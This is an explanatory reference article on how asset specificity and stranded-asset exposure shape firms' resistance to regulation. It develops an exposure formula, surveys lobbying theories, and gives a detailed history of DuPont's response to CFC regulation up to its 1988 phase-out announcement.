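# Asset specificity and stranded-asset exposure as predictors of industry resistance to regulation

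## What does it mean for an asset to be specific or stranded?

Asset specificity is the fraction of an asset's value that disappears when the asset moves from its present use to its next-best use. A stranded asset is one that loses much or all of its value before the end of its expected life because rules, technology or demand change. Economists developed the concept of specificity to explain why firms make some things themselves and buy others, and political scientists later used it to explain which firms lobby governments. Stranding is now a standard term in the debate over climate policy. Together, the two ideas suggest a way to predict how a company will respond to a proposed regulation, based on what it owns, how much of that property's value the rule would remove, and whether the company could use the property for something else.

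Suppose a new rule would cost each of two firms $1 billion. One is a diversified firm worth $50 billion. It would lose 2% of its value, which it might make up in a year of ordinary growth. The other is a single-business firm worth $1.25 billion. It would lose 80% of its value and might not survive. Does that difference predict whether a firm will fight the rule, put up with it or offer to help write it? Most of the evidence comes from three industries: chlorofluorocarbon makers, oil and coal companies, and developers of advanced AI.

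Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used for decades as refrigerants, aerosol propellants and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Governments responded with the Montreal Protocol, a treaty agreed in September 1987 and in force from 1989, which required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Revisions in 1990 and 1992 required a full phase-out, by 1996 in industrial countries and by 2010 in developing ones. Every member state of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty. DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, but they were a small part of its very large business.

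A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Safety rules for these companies are legal duties meant to reduce severe risks from AI. The mildest require little more than publishing a safety plan, and the strictest would limit training.

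### Specific, costly and sunk

The economist Oliver Williamson did most to establish the idea of asset specificity. His transaction cost economics addressed a question Ronald Coase had asked in 1937, which was why a firm produces some of what it needs and buys the rest. Williamson's answer focused on what happens after two parties sign a contract. A supplier that has built a plant around one customer's needs cannot change customers as easily as a buyer of generic goods can change suppliers. Once each side depends on the other, there is a case for putting both under one owner. *The Logic of Economic Organization* (Williamson 1988) defines specificity by how far an owner can redeploy an asset "without sacrifice of productive value". Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), lists forms of specificity well beyond machinery, including location, brand names and skills learned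 on the job.

*Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) describes a converted motel that then housed the economics department of the University of California at Riverside. Each office had its own bathroom and shower, and the department had a swimming pool. Motel guests pay for these amenities, but they probably don't help anyone do economics. The building kept some of its value because it could still be used as offices, but it lost the value that came from the showers and pool.

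*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) describes a hypothetical printing press. A publisher pays the owner $5,500 a day, which leaves $4,000 after running costs of $1,500. If moved elsewhere, the press would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. Three quarters of its net earnings therefore depend on its staying where it is, a specificity of 0.75. If a second publisher at the same site would pay $3,500, or $2,000 after costs, the owner would lose only half of those earnings if the first publisher dropped out, so specificity falls to 0.5.

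That lower figure holds only if the other publisher is still in business. Regulation differs here from the commercial disputes that interested Williamson, because a rule against printing at the site would remove both customers at once and return specificity to 0.75. Williamson drew the distinction between industry-specific and firm-specific assets from a study of American railways. Oversized rail cars for carrying automobile parts were specific to the industry, since they could pass from one carmaker to another at no loss, but the racks that held the parts inside them suited only one firm. If one firm fails, only firm-specific assets lose value, but a rule that binds the whole industry can also reduce the value of industry-specific assets, because the rivals who might buy them face the same rule.

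An asset's specificity depends on how much less it would be worth in another use than it is worth now. Even a cheap asset can be specific, such as a mould that fits one discontinued part and may be worth nothing to anybody else. Cash is the extreme case of low specificity, whatever the amount. Williamson noted that specificity is related to sunk cost, but the two differ because sunk cost is what the owner paid and cannot recover. The price paid years ago is mostly irrelevant to predicting how the owner will feel about a rule. Suppose a company paid $10 million for a machine that is now worth $2 million in its present use and $1.8 million to a buyer in another trade. The sunk cost is $8.2 million, but a ban on the present use would take away only $200,000. Or suppose a company bought pasture for $1 million and then found $100 million worth of oil beneath it. It could still sell the land as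 pasture for what it paid, so nothing is sunk, but a ban on drilling would remove 99% of the land's value.

Measured specificity is high almost everywhere. Ramey and Shapiro followed the equipment of three Californian aerospace plants that closed after the Cold War, and found that it was worth on average 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. They mention a machine for shaping large aircraft parts that cost $5 million new and sold at auction for $2,500. Other aerospace firms paid more than outsiders, even though their industry was shrinking. Kermani and Ma's *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* covers nearly 50 industries, using the estimates of liquidation value that American companies must file in bankruptcy. In the average industry, plant and equipment would recover 35% of its book value. The figure was 24% for chemicals, 23% for coal mining and 49% for oil and gas extraction.

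On those numbers, a chemical plant is more specific than an oil producer's equipment, which makes it hard to explain by specificity alone why oil companies might resist regulation harder than CFC makers. Part of the difficulty is the measure. Kermani and Ma compared liquidation value with cost because value in present use is hard to establish for each type of asset. The natural buyer of a bankrupt producer's drilling equipment is also another producer, so the 49% is informative about what one failing oil company could recover in a working oil industry, but much less so about what any of them could recover under a rule against oil. Other quantities also matter, including the asset's share of the firm.

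The liquidation value of knowledge is even harder to estimate. Kermani and Ma found that intangible assets such as patents, licences and customer data recovered about 25% of book value on average, not far below plant and equipment. *Intangible Asset Specificity* (Payne-Mann and Sloan, 2026) puts the figure at under 3%. Accounting rules keep most of what a firm spends on developing its own intangibles off the balance sheet, so the earlier calculation counted the proceeds from selling them but left out much of the cost of creating them. For AMR, the parent of American Airlines, this produced a recovery rate of 421% on intangibles, which fell to 89% once Payne-Mann and Sloan added an estimate of the missing investment. They concede that such estimates are rough. Still, a recovery of four times the recorded cost strongly suggests that some of the cost is missing, and the estimate of under 3%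 is more believable for companies whose main asset is knowledge.

### How assets become stranded

An asset can be specific for its whole life without ever being stranded. *Stranded Assets in the Transition to a Carbon-Free Economy* (van der Ploeg and Rezai, 2019) gives two conditions for stranding. What the asset can earn must change unexpectedly, and the underlying capital must be costly or impossible to shift to productive use elsewhere. The second condition is specificity. The change must be unexpected because a buyer who foresees a ban pays less for the asset and so has little left to lose when the ban arrives.

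Climate policy is the usual example, but the term was used earlier in the electricity industry. Utilities had borrowed to build power stations under regulated prices. When governments opened their markets, newcomers with cheaper plants could take the utilities' customers, but the utilities still had their debts. Park's 2024 encyclopedia entry, *Stranded Assets*, lists the possible causes as environmental damage and changes in policy, technology, market conditions, social norms and finance. Her example of environmental damage is the Californian utility PG&E, which went bankrupt after the growing risk of wildfires had stranded parts of its grid. Only some of these causes lead to a political fight, because a company can lobby against a carbon tax but has nobody to lobby when a competing technology such as batteries gets cheaper.

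The loss can also come long before anything closes. Van der Ploeg and Rezai distinguish physical stranding (fuel left in the ground, idle pipelines and refineries) from financial stranding, in which asset prices fall as soon as investors learn of a coming policy. If investors doubt that the government will implement it, prices fall only partially at the announcement and fall again once that doubt is gone. Owners therefore have a reason to act while a rule is still a proposal.

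Selling an asset does not remove the conflict either. Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, use the term climate-forcing assets for property, such as oil fields, whose use adds to climate change. They point out that the owner of a coal mine may find a buyer at a price that climate policy has not affected, but the buyer then has the same interest in defending the mine. Von Dulong, Gard-Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Stranded Assets*, expect the owners of threatened assets to resist climate policy. Campiglio et al. (2026) accordingly include political and legal costs, as well as economic ones, in the cost of retiring fossil assets early.

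### A simple measure of exposure

Exposure is the net share of a firm's value that a rule would remove after the firm redeploys what it can and collects any gains from the rule. The formula below is this reference's own illustration, not a standard measure. Let *s* be the threatened asset's share of the firm's value, *d* the fraction of the asset's value that the rule removes if the asset stays in its present use, σ (sigma) the asset's specificity, and *g* the firm's gains from the rule as a share of its value. Gains might come from selling a substitute for the regulated product, from harm to a worse-placed rival, or from compensation.

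Once the rule is in force, the owner can leave the asset where it is and keep a fraction 1 − *d* of its value, or move it and keep 1 − σ. A sensible owner takes whichever is larger, and so loses whichever of *d* and σ is smaller:

exposure = *s* × min(*d*, σ) − *g*

The two firms described earlier each own a threatened asset worth $1 billion. For the diversified firm, the asset is 2% of the firm's value (*s* = 0.02). The rule bans the present use outright (*d* = 1), but the plant can make something else at a 70% loss of the asset's value (σ = 0.7), and the firm also sells a substitute on which it gains 1% of the firm's value (*g* = 0.01). Its exposure is 0.02 × 0.7 − 0.01 = 0.004, or 0.4%. It loses $700 million on the asset and gains $500 million on the substitute. For the single-business firm, the asset is 80% of the firm's value (*s* = 0.8). The rule removes only half the asset's value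 (*d* = 0.5), but the asset has almost no other use (σ = 0.95) and the firm gains nothing (*g* = 0). Its exposure is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%. The asset's share of firm value is 40 times as large for the single-business firm as for the diversified firm, and the exposure is 100 times as large.

Specificity makes no difference under a mild rule, because the owner does better to keep the asset in its current use and absorb the loss. The single-business firm's exposure would still be 40% if its asset's specificity were 0.6 instead of 0.95. Specificity would affect the firm's exposure only under a stricter rule, such as an outright ban, which would raise exposure to 76% at a specificity of 0.95. Exposure can also be negative. If the diversified firm's gain from its substitute were 2% of its value instead of 1%, the rule would leave it 0.6% better off.

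The formula is crude. It assumes that the rule is certain and that assets can be redeployed instantly, whereas the aerospace plants took several years to wind down and sell their equipment. It also assumes that σ is fixed, but Kermani and Ma found that assets sell for less when their industry is doing badly, as an industry newly under a severe rule is likely to be. Assuming instant redeployment and a fixed σ probably makes the formula understate the losses of firms with specific assets.

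Debt increases shareholders' percentage loss. Lenders have first claim on a firm's value, so any fall in that value comes out of the shareholders' part first. If debt makes up a fraction *b* of the firm's value, shareholders lose exposure ÷ (1 − *b*) of their stake, up to 100%. If each firm's debt equals half its value, the diversified firm's shareholders lose 0.8% instead of 0.4%, and the single-business firm's shareholders lose 80% instead of 40%. If debt were 60% of the single-business firm's value, its shareholders would lose everything.

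### Stance and lobbying intensity

Exposure is an amount of money, and it might predict a firm's stance, which is whether the firm supports, opposes or seeks to amend a rule. Lobbying intensity is how much money and effort the firm spends to influence the rule, whichever side it takes. Stance and lobbying intensity are easy to confuse because spending leaves records that researchers can count and positions often do not. Colgan and colleagues report that the five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on lobbying over climate. This spending shows that the companies care about the outcome, but researchers would have to read what the lobbyists asked for to learn which outcome the companies wanted.

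An early attempt to apply Williamson's economic concept of specificity to politics was also about political effort. In *Asset Specificity and the Political Behavior of Firms*, Alt, Carlsen and colleagues (1999) studied Norwegian firms in the 1980s, when oil money funded government subsidies. They used research spending and the immobility of jobs as indicators of specific assets. Managers and workers in firms with more of these assets were more likely to approach parliament and government together, regardless of the firm's size or dependence on exports. The firms were asking for help against competition, not for relief from a rule. This supports the idea that people turn to politics to protect their assets and skills when they have few other uses for them. The study doesn't show whether a firm facing a regulation will oppose it or ask for changes.

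## Why should the size of a threatened loss shape a firm's politics?

The two firms in the earlier example would each lose $1 billion under a new rule, but one is worth $50 billion and the other $1.25 billion. If a lobbying campaign costs $20 million and makes the rule five percentage points less likely, it saves either firm an expected $50 million, so it is worth the money to both. In this calculation, only the dollar loss matters, not its share of the firm's value. Economists and political scientists can explain fairly well why a large dollar loss leads to lobbying. To explain why a large share should matter as well, they need further assumptions, which are easier to dispute.

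### Moving capital or fighting the rule

The oldest part of the account comes from the specific-factors model of trade, in which some land, capital and skill can move between industries and some cannot. Frieden and Rogowski (1996), in *The Impact of the International Economy on National Policies*, give the example of land that is good only for growing wine. Its price follows the expected price of wine, whatever happens to farm prices in general. If cheap foreign wine arrives, the owner bears the whole loss, while a neighbour whose field would grow wheat just as well can change crops, so only the vineyard owner has a reason to lobby for protection. The vineyard owner also gains most if foreign markets open to local wine.

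An older model, built on a theorem by Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson, assumes that labour and capital move freely within a country, and predicts that trade will set workers against owners of capital, whatever their industry. If skills and machinery are specific to an industry, carworkers and carmakers should instead take the same side, because imported cars hurt both. Frieden and Rogowski cite the economist Stephen Magee, who argued in 1978 that American trade lobbying since the war had mostly followed industry lines. The two models may apply over different lengths of time. A car plant can't easily be put to another use this year, but over twenty years it wears out and its owners can put the money into something else. If so, firms should resist a rule less when it gives them long notice.

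Owners who cannot move an asset might still sell it. Frieden (1991), in *Invested Interests*, treats selling and lobbying as imperfect substitutes. He reasons that if American carmakers facing Japanese competition could sell all their equipment to the Japanese at a profit, they would have much less reason to lobby for protection, as would autoworkers if they could sell their skills and seniority. No such market exists, so they lobby. The comparison with regulation is imperfect. Japanese competition leaves the equipment useful in Japan, and a ban in one country likewise leaves foreign buyers for the machinery, but a worldwide ban does not. The same plant is therefore more specific under a treaty that bans its use worldwide than under a national law.

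Being stuck in an industry can also raise the return on lobbying. Frieden points out that investors hesitate to enter a business they could not easily leave. Newcomers are therefore slower to compete away the profits from a favourable policy, so the firms that lobbied for it keep more of those profits. Sawant (2012), in *Asset Specificity and Corporate Political Activity in Regulated Industries*, builds on Williamson's case for common ownership, proposing that favourable public policy can also protect specific assets and that a regulated firm will choose politics when it is the cheaper of the two.

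### Few losers and many winners

People who have a reason to lobby do not always do so. The economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups have trouble organising because each member enjoys the result whether or not he helped. Imagine a rule that costs five firms $200 million each and is worth $20 to each of 100 million people. Its benefits are twice its costs, but hardly anyone will spend an afternoon lobbying for $20, while the five firms can easily agree on a strategy.

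The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the same idea to sort regulation into four types, according to whether few or many people bear the costs and whether few or many receive the benefits.

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight each other | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody, often a campaign group, must organise the beneficiaries |
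| **Many people pay** | Client politics: the beneficiaries meet little opposition | Majoritarian politics: neither side finds it easy to organise |

Rules against pollution usually begin as what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics, in which a few firms bear the costs and the general public benefits. His scheme accounts for the number of losers but not for how much each loses relative to its size. Five very large, diversified firms could easily organise against a rule, but they might not choose to if it would barely affect any of them.

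Frieden (2026), in *The Political Economy of Policies for Structural Change*, thinks pessimism about organised interests can go too far. Industries that buy from a protected supplier have good reason to oppose the protection, and mass organisations such as the AARP, which represents older Americans, do form. He is less hopeful about the firms that a policy would create. Many potential exporters fail to support free trade because they do not know they will become exporters, and the future winners from climate policy may be just as unaware. Battery companies that do not yet exist cannot lobby for the policy, while an oil company already knows what it owns and can estimate what it would lose.

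### The value of delay

A firm can profit from opposing a rule even if it only delays it. For example, a mine might have ten years of coal left, earn $100 million a year and be worthless if it closed. Ignoring interest, an immediate ban would cost the owner $1 billion, while a ban that starts in five years would cost half as much. Delaying the ban for five years through hearings, lawsuits and further studies is therefore worth as much to the owner as a 50% chance of defeating it.

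Uncertainty adds another reason to wait. Suppose a firm could spend $100 million on a plant to make a product that complies with a new rule. The plant will be worth $180 million if the rule survives the next election and $40 million if a new government repeals it. At even odds, building now brings an expected profit of $10 million. Waiting for the election, and building only if the rule survives, brings an expected $40 million, less whatever the firm loses by starting late. Economists call the difference the option value of waiting. It exists because the plant is specific; if the firm could resell the plant for the full $100 million after a repeal, it would lose nothing by building at once.

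Firms do seem to behave this way. *Climate Investment Irreversibility* (Ceccarelli, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of business relationships to study how companies responded to carbon prices around the world. It classes joint ventures and research collaborations as hard to reverse and supply contracts as easy to reverse, though this division is rough because some supply contracts are very hard to get out of. Carbon prices alone were associated mainly with an increase in easily reversed arrangements. Firms entered more hard-to-reverse arrangements where a carbon price coincided with a stable political environment. In the United States, they entered more of these under President Biden than under President Trump.

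Ceccarelli and colleagues studied investment, not lobbying, but their result suggests that a firm can discourage rivals from building substitutes by keeping a rule's future in doubt. This also limits the number of companies with a reason to defend the rule later, because a company that has built a compliant plant owns a specific asset whose value depends on the rule.

### When survival is at stake

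Colgan, Green and Hale combined most of these ideas in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*. They contrast climate-forcing assets with climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal property and fisheries, which lose value as the climate warms. Owners of each kind can protect the value of their assets only by reducing the value of the other kind. Many owners hold both, and some assets, such as an oil rig in a hurricane zone, are both. They therefore place owners on a spectrum according to what they hold and how much it would cost to exchange it for something else. Oil companies are near one end, because their reserves, drilling technology and refineries are useful only for fossil fuels. Owners of vulnerable property who cannot sell without a large loss are at the other end. Many financial firms are in between, because they own a mixture and can change it about as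 fast as they can trade.

In their definition, politics becomes existential when something of central importance to the owner is at stake and the owner could lose it entirely. A tariff that makes avocados too expensive is ordinary politics, because people can eat something else. The two conditions fit the exposure formula fairly well. Central importance means that the asset is a large share of the firm (*s*), and total loss means that both the damage from the rule (*d*) and the asset's specificity (σ) are close to 1. A diversified firm that has to close a minor product line does not face existential politics, because the line was never central. Neither does an oil company facing a modest carbon tax, because the tax does not threaten to eliminate its central business.

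The share of its value that a company could lose may matter because it affects whether the company survives. A company that loses 2% keeps its managers, its credit and nearly all its staff, while one that loses 80% may go bankrupt, and its managers and workers then lose jobs, seniority and skills that were never on its balance sheet. Colgan and colleagues count labour as an asset for this reason, and note that a coal miner who retrains for solar work may have to accept lower pay. Managers also decide whether the company fights the regulation, so the threat to their own jobs can influence that decision. The larger company, which would lose only 2%, probably has many other dealings with the same government and would not want to jeopardise them over such a small share of its value.

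The firm worth $1.25 billion has more to fear, but the firm worth $50 billion can afford a much longer lobbying campaign. Colgan and colleagues assume that political power increases with the value of an owner's assets. Wealthy owners can pay for lobbying, and governments are reluctant to damage a valuable industry even if its owners don't lobby. This creates a feedback in their theory, because a policy that reduces the value of oil fields also weakens opposition to the next policy, while owners who successfully defend their oil fields keep the means to do so again.

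The same feedback helps explain why governments cannot easily buy off the losers. If a rule does more good than harm, the winners could in principle compensate the owners of the lost assets and still be better off. *Protection as a Commitment Problem* (Davis, 2019) modelled the equivalent choice in trade policy. An industry that accepts payments in exchange for open markets will shrink and lose the influence it would need to keep the payments coming. It may therefore prefer protection, even though everyone would be better off with reliable, permanent payments. A coal company offered annual compensation for closing its mines would likewise worry that the payments would stop once it had lost its influence.

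Colgan and colleagues trace climate politics through Wilson's types. Until the mid-1990s, environmental groups did most of the campaigning, and the owners of fossil assets could largely rely on their importance to the economy while casting doubt on climate science. From the late 1990s the threat became more serious and both sides organised. Colgan and colleagues expect the fight to become existential as more owners on each side face ruin. They also expect some owners to change sides, or "flip", when the balance of their assets tips from climate-forcing to climate-vulnerable, or the reverse, or when they come to expect that it will. Flipping differs from the case Amanda Kennard has studied, in which a firm supports a costly rule because it would cost competitors more.

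Their main example of flipping, the car companies that began to support climate policy once they hoped to sell electric vehicles, does not fit the two categories well, because a factory for electric cars is not especially vulnerable to floods or heat. In *Existential Politics*, a book that develops the theory, Green (2025) adds a third category, green assets. These are assets that a low-carbon economy would need, such as wind turbines, solar panels and electric vehicles. Green argues that the main struggle is between fossil and green owners, and that governments should use tax, trade and investment rules to enrich green owners and weaken fossil owners.

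The book also attacks carbon pricing, offsets and net-zero pledges, which in Green's view leave fossil assets largely intact. Green told Drilled, a climate news outlet, that carbon prices tend to lead to greater efficiency or fuel switching, neither of which threatens an oil company's business. If that is right, an oil company can sincerely support a low carbon tax and still be ready to fight hard against a limit on drilling. It therefore makes little sense to ask how exposed a company is to "climate policy" in general.

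A firm that comes to support a policy may still fail to save it. The Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate law, let American buyers of electric vehicles claim a $7,500 tax credit. Green's *It's Time To Target The Political Power Of Polluters* recounts that when the Trump administration moved to end the credit, Ford and General Motors lobbied to keep it because their own battery production now depended on it. Congress still repealed the credit.

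### Owners who did not behave as predicted

Colgan and colleagues describe the balance of assets as a good first approximation and concede that culture, identity and institutions also shape what people want. They mention Norway, which is rich in oil but relatively favourable to climate policy. Norway fits their account fairly well, because it has converted a good deal of its oil wealth into a sovereign wealth fund, and a country with diversified savings has less to lose from the decline of oil. In their other example, the Polish town of Belchatow, people would resist the closure of the coal mine and power plants for reasons that no estimate of asset value would include. The company that runs them employs 8,000 people directly, and the town venerates St Barbara, the patron saint of miners, and has an "on" button for its logo.

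But this kind of attachment does not always last. In *Asset Revaluation and Beyond*, a reply to Colgan and colleagues, Paterson observes that people from Britain's mining communities often oppose new coal mines, even if they remain nostalgic for the old ones. They remember what coal did to miners' health.

Paterson's main objection is that the owners of vulnerable assets have done much less than the theory expects. The Netherlands has much to fear from rising seas but has been rather half-hearted about acting on climate change. The Maldives has spoken forcefully at the United Nations, but its own emissions per person roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2016. Paterson argues that this is to be expected because greenhouse gases take a decade or more to have their full effect and energy systems take years to replace. While cutting emissions could still save a house on the Florida coast, the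 danger does not feel existential, and by the time the house is in mortal danger, it is too late for cuts to save it. He proposes replacing vulnerable assets in the theory with "climate saving assets", which closely resemble the green assets in Green's book.

In 2017, institutional investors with $22 trillion in assets asked the G20 governments to keep supporting the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting global warming. But van ’t Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026), in *Housing and the politics of climate adaptation*, report that banks and insurers have since abandoned important decarbonisation initiatives. They conclude that asset owners protect their assets rather than the planet. Their study is of Dutch housing, chosen because a coalition of vulnerable owners was especially likely to appear there. They estimate that climate damage, mostly to foundations and from water, could cost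 the sector €36 billion to €91 billion by 2050. Dutch owners have organised, but to make the state carry more of the losses rather than to demand lower emissions. Lenders want better disclosure of which houses are at risk, which homeowners have reason to dislike because it could lower prices now.

The Dutch case does not cleanly refute the theory, because building owners' net wealth far exceeds the expected damage and most of them do not face total loss. But it does show that the size of a loss is a poor guide to which remedy an owner will ask for. A Dutch homeowner can do almost nothing about global warming but might persuade the government to pay for new foundations. A company facing a regulation is in a much simpler position, because the rule causes the loss and blocking the rule prevents it. The theory should therefore be better at predicting who opposes a rule than who supports it.

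### Would a diversified firm lobby less?

Diversification complicates the prediction, because a policy may help some of a company's businesses and hurt others. Foster's draft paper *Testing theories of lobbying* (2021) shows that firms with a single business should spend more on lobbying than diversified firms if lobbyists buy favours, but less if they supply information.

Foster's model of buying favours has a politician who can shift costs from one industry to another. A firm with capital *k*₁ in the first industry and *k*₂ in the second gains from such a shift in proportion to the difference between them. The firm's expected payment to the politician is

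(*k*₁ − *k*₂)² × (2 − *t*) × θ ÷ 4

where θ (theta) is how much the politician cares about money and *t* is the probability that the firm, and not the politician, gets to propose the deal. For firms of equal total size, the payment is highest when all the capital is in one industry. A firm that divides its capital 75 to 25 pays a quarter as much, and a firm that divides it equally pays nothing, since whatever it gained in one business it would lose in the other.

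In the model where lobbyists supply information, a politician is considering a policy that would help one industry and hurt another, but does not know which effect is larger. Firms know but cannot prove it. A firm that operates only in the first industry would praise the policy in either case, so the politician learns nothing from it and the firm has no reason to hire a lobbyist. Suppose instead that a firm has 50 units of capital in each industry. A good policy saves $2 per unit in the first industry and costs $1 per unit in the second, while a bad policy saves $1 and costs $2. The firm gains $50 from the good policy and loses $50 from the bad one, so it benefits from telling the truth. If it had 90 units in the first industry and 10 in the second, it would gain from both policies, and the politician could not rely on its support as evidence that the policy was good. Diversification helps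 only when a firm's interests are balanced enough to match the public's. Even then, the politician must care about both industries, and the expected gain must cover the cost of the lobbyist.

Foster also tested the two predictions on North American companies, but the draft's abstract and introduction report opposite findings, so the draft does not establish which model is more accurate. Neither model gives special weight to a single-business firm's opinion, because the firm pays for what it wants in the first model and nobody believes the firm in the second.

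Both models concern firms whose businesses have opposing interests in the same policy, such as a company that sells both oil and renewable energy. A company that makes cars and pianos is also diversified, but a rule on car exhausts affects only its car business. It may still lobby less than a pure carmaker of the same total size, because its car business is smaller and starting to lobby is expensive. If the rule would cost it $300 million instead of $1 billion, the $20 million campaign would save it an expected $15 million and would not be worth running, whatever the size of its piano business.

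## How much did CFC makers stand to lose, and what did they do?

CFCs accounted for about 2% of DuPont's sales, the same share as the threatened asset in the earlier example of a $50 billion firm. DuPont resisted regulation for twelve years after Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning, even though, judging by sales alone, it had little reason to. It endorsed international limits in September 1986, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

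### A small part of a large company

The 2% figure is often repeated, but no company document that supports it has come to light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a detailed history written with the help of DuPont officials, gives no share. American press reports from 1988 allow a rough check. *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, in the Los Angeles Times, put the world market at $2.7 billion a year, and Gannes's *A Down-to-Earth Job*, in Fortune, credited DuPont with 25% of world production. Together they imply CFC sales of $675 million, slightly more than 2% of DuPont's total sales, which were then a little over $30 billion a year. According to Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, the director of the company's Freon division, which made its CFCs, put the world market at $3 billion, and that would raise the share to about 2.5%. Both calculations assume that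 DuPont's share of world CFC revenue matched its share of tonnage. They also count the sales of Conoco, the oil company DuPont had bought in 1981, so CFCs were a larger part of the chemical business alone.

The share of profits is harder to establish. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the two most common CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, which suggests a share below 2%. But the solvent CFC-113 was more profitable, and *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, in The Christian Science Monitor, cites a Wall Street analyst who said DuPont's CFC profits had risen by half between 1986 and 1987. Even if DuPont had had to scrap every CFC plant and had nothing else to offer its customers, it would probably have lost around 2% of its value.

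None of the other producers seems to have published what share of its sales came from CFCs. In March 1987 the British government would not tell parliament the country's share of the European market, explaining that Britain had only two producers and each could have worked out the other's share (Hansard, *HC Deb 30 March 1987*). The larger was Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a diversified chemical company like DuPont. Atochem, the French producer, belonged to the oil group Elf Aquitaine, and Allied-Signal, the second-largest American producer, had a big aerospace business. Some of the smaller producers also belonged to companies that mainly did something else, such as Kaiser Aluminum & Chemical, which appears on a list of producers from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The producers' dependence on CFCs therefore probably did not differ enough to explain their different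 positions on regulation. DuPont backed international limits a year before governments agreed the treaty, while Atochem, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), opposed them until the end of the negotiations.

### Twelve years of resistance

DuPont supported some environmental laws while resisting rules aimed at its own products, as Maxwell and Briscoe observe. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became its chairman in 1974, thought the chemical industry's habit of public resistance was harming it. Under him, DuPont worked with Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. In 1980 it broke with the industry's trade association to endorse a version of the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites.

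DuPont and other chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into research on whether CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and DuPont urged Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Its spokesmen also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* (Linden, 1993) reports that DuPont constantly challenged Rowland, and that Rowland thought its aggressiveness discouraged other scientists in the field.

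In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its aerosol cans. Other large consumer companies did the same, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. American producers then had more capacity than they could use and could not raise their prices, which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. European governments rejected the American approach, so ICI and Atochem kept supplying aerosol makers. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, American producers lost about 20% of the world market because of the ban. The ban left DuPont with a less valuable CFC business to defend, but also gave it good reason to fear another rule that applied only in the United States.

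In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its limits to other uses, including refrigeration, and eventually to ban CFCs. DuPont responded by helping to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought the producers together with their customers. This was unusual, because producers and users generally want different things from the government. DuPont could lose 2% of its value, but the users feared losing far more. They also gave the alliance wider political reach, because the few chemical companies had plants in only a few congressional districts, while small refrigeration firms were everywhere. Senator John Chafee of Rhode Island told Linden about the "parade of CFC users" who came to warn him about their businesses.

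DuPont had also looked for substitutes during the late 1970s. Linden puts the cost at $15 million and Falkner at about $70 million, figures too far apart to reconcile. The company reported in 1980 that several compounds were safe enough for the ozone layer and physically suitable for some uses. But it nearly stopped the research after Ronald Reagan's election that November because it no longer expected further regulation. Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes could never hope to compete because they cost more. Customers would not buy a more expensive product unless regulation removed the cheaper one, so the research made commercial sense only if regulation was likely. With the research nearly stopped, DuPont also had less to gain from any later regulation.

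For a few years the science seemed to support waiting. Reports by the National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 lowered the expected ozone loss from more than 10% to between 2% and 4%. A section of the 1983 report suggested that the loss would be modest if CFC production stayed flat, and DuPont's representatives repeatedly told meetings that the market was mature. When the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said in a 1984 talk that the market was growing, a DuPont manager called his figures scandalously wrong. But output did grow, by roughly 7% a year after the 1982 recession, and a trade journal had predicted growth of 4% to 5% as early as March 1983. In March 1986 the EPA confronted the industry with three independent studies of future growth. DuPont officials insisted that they had not known before that year that the market would grow, which Linden finds far-fetched for the world's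 largest producer.

### From a limit to a phase-out

British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to review the evidence using the higher production forecasts. They found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried. In September DuPont announced that it had changed its position. It now supported a treaty to limit worldwide emissions and asked that any further American rules be consistent with the treaty. It estimated that substitutes could be on the market in about five years, given the right incentives, but did not ask anybody to cut existing production.

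DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to move to substitutes, while the EPA wanted the change made in ten. The company eventually supported the Montreal Protocol's 50% cut. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough. Before the treaty, they would accept only limits that left them room to grow.

The chronology *Additional Dates of Interest* records that in February 1988 three American senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman refused in early March. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists whose only industry member was McFarland, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out production. A company spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that most CFCs would be gone by the end of the century if DuPont could develop non-toxic substitutes and a commercial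 way to make them (*Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*).

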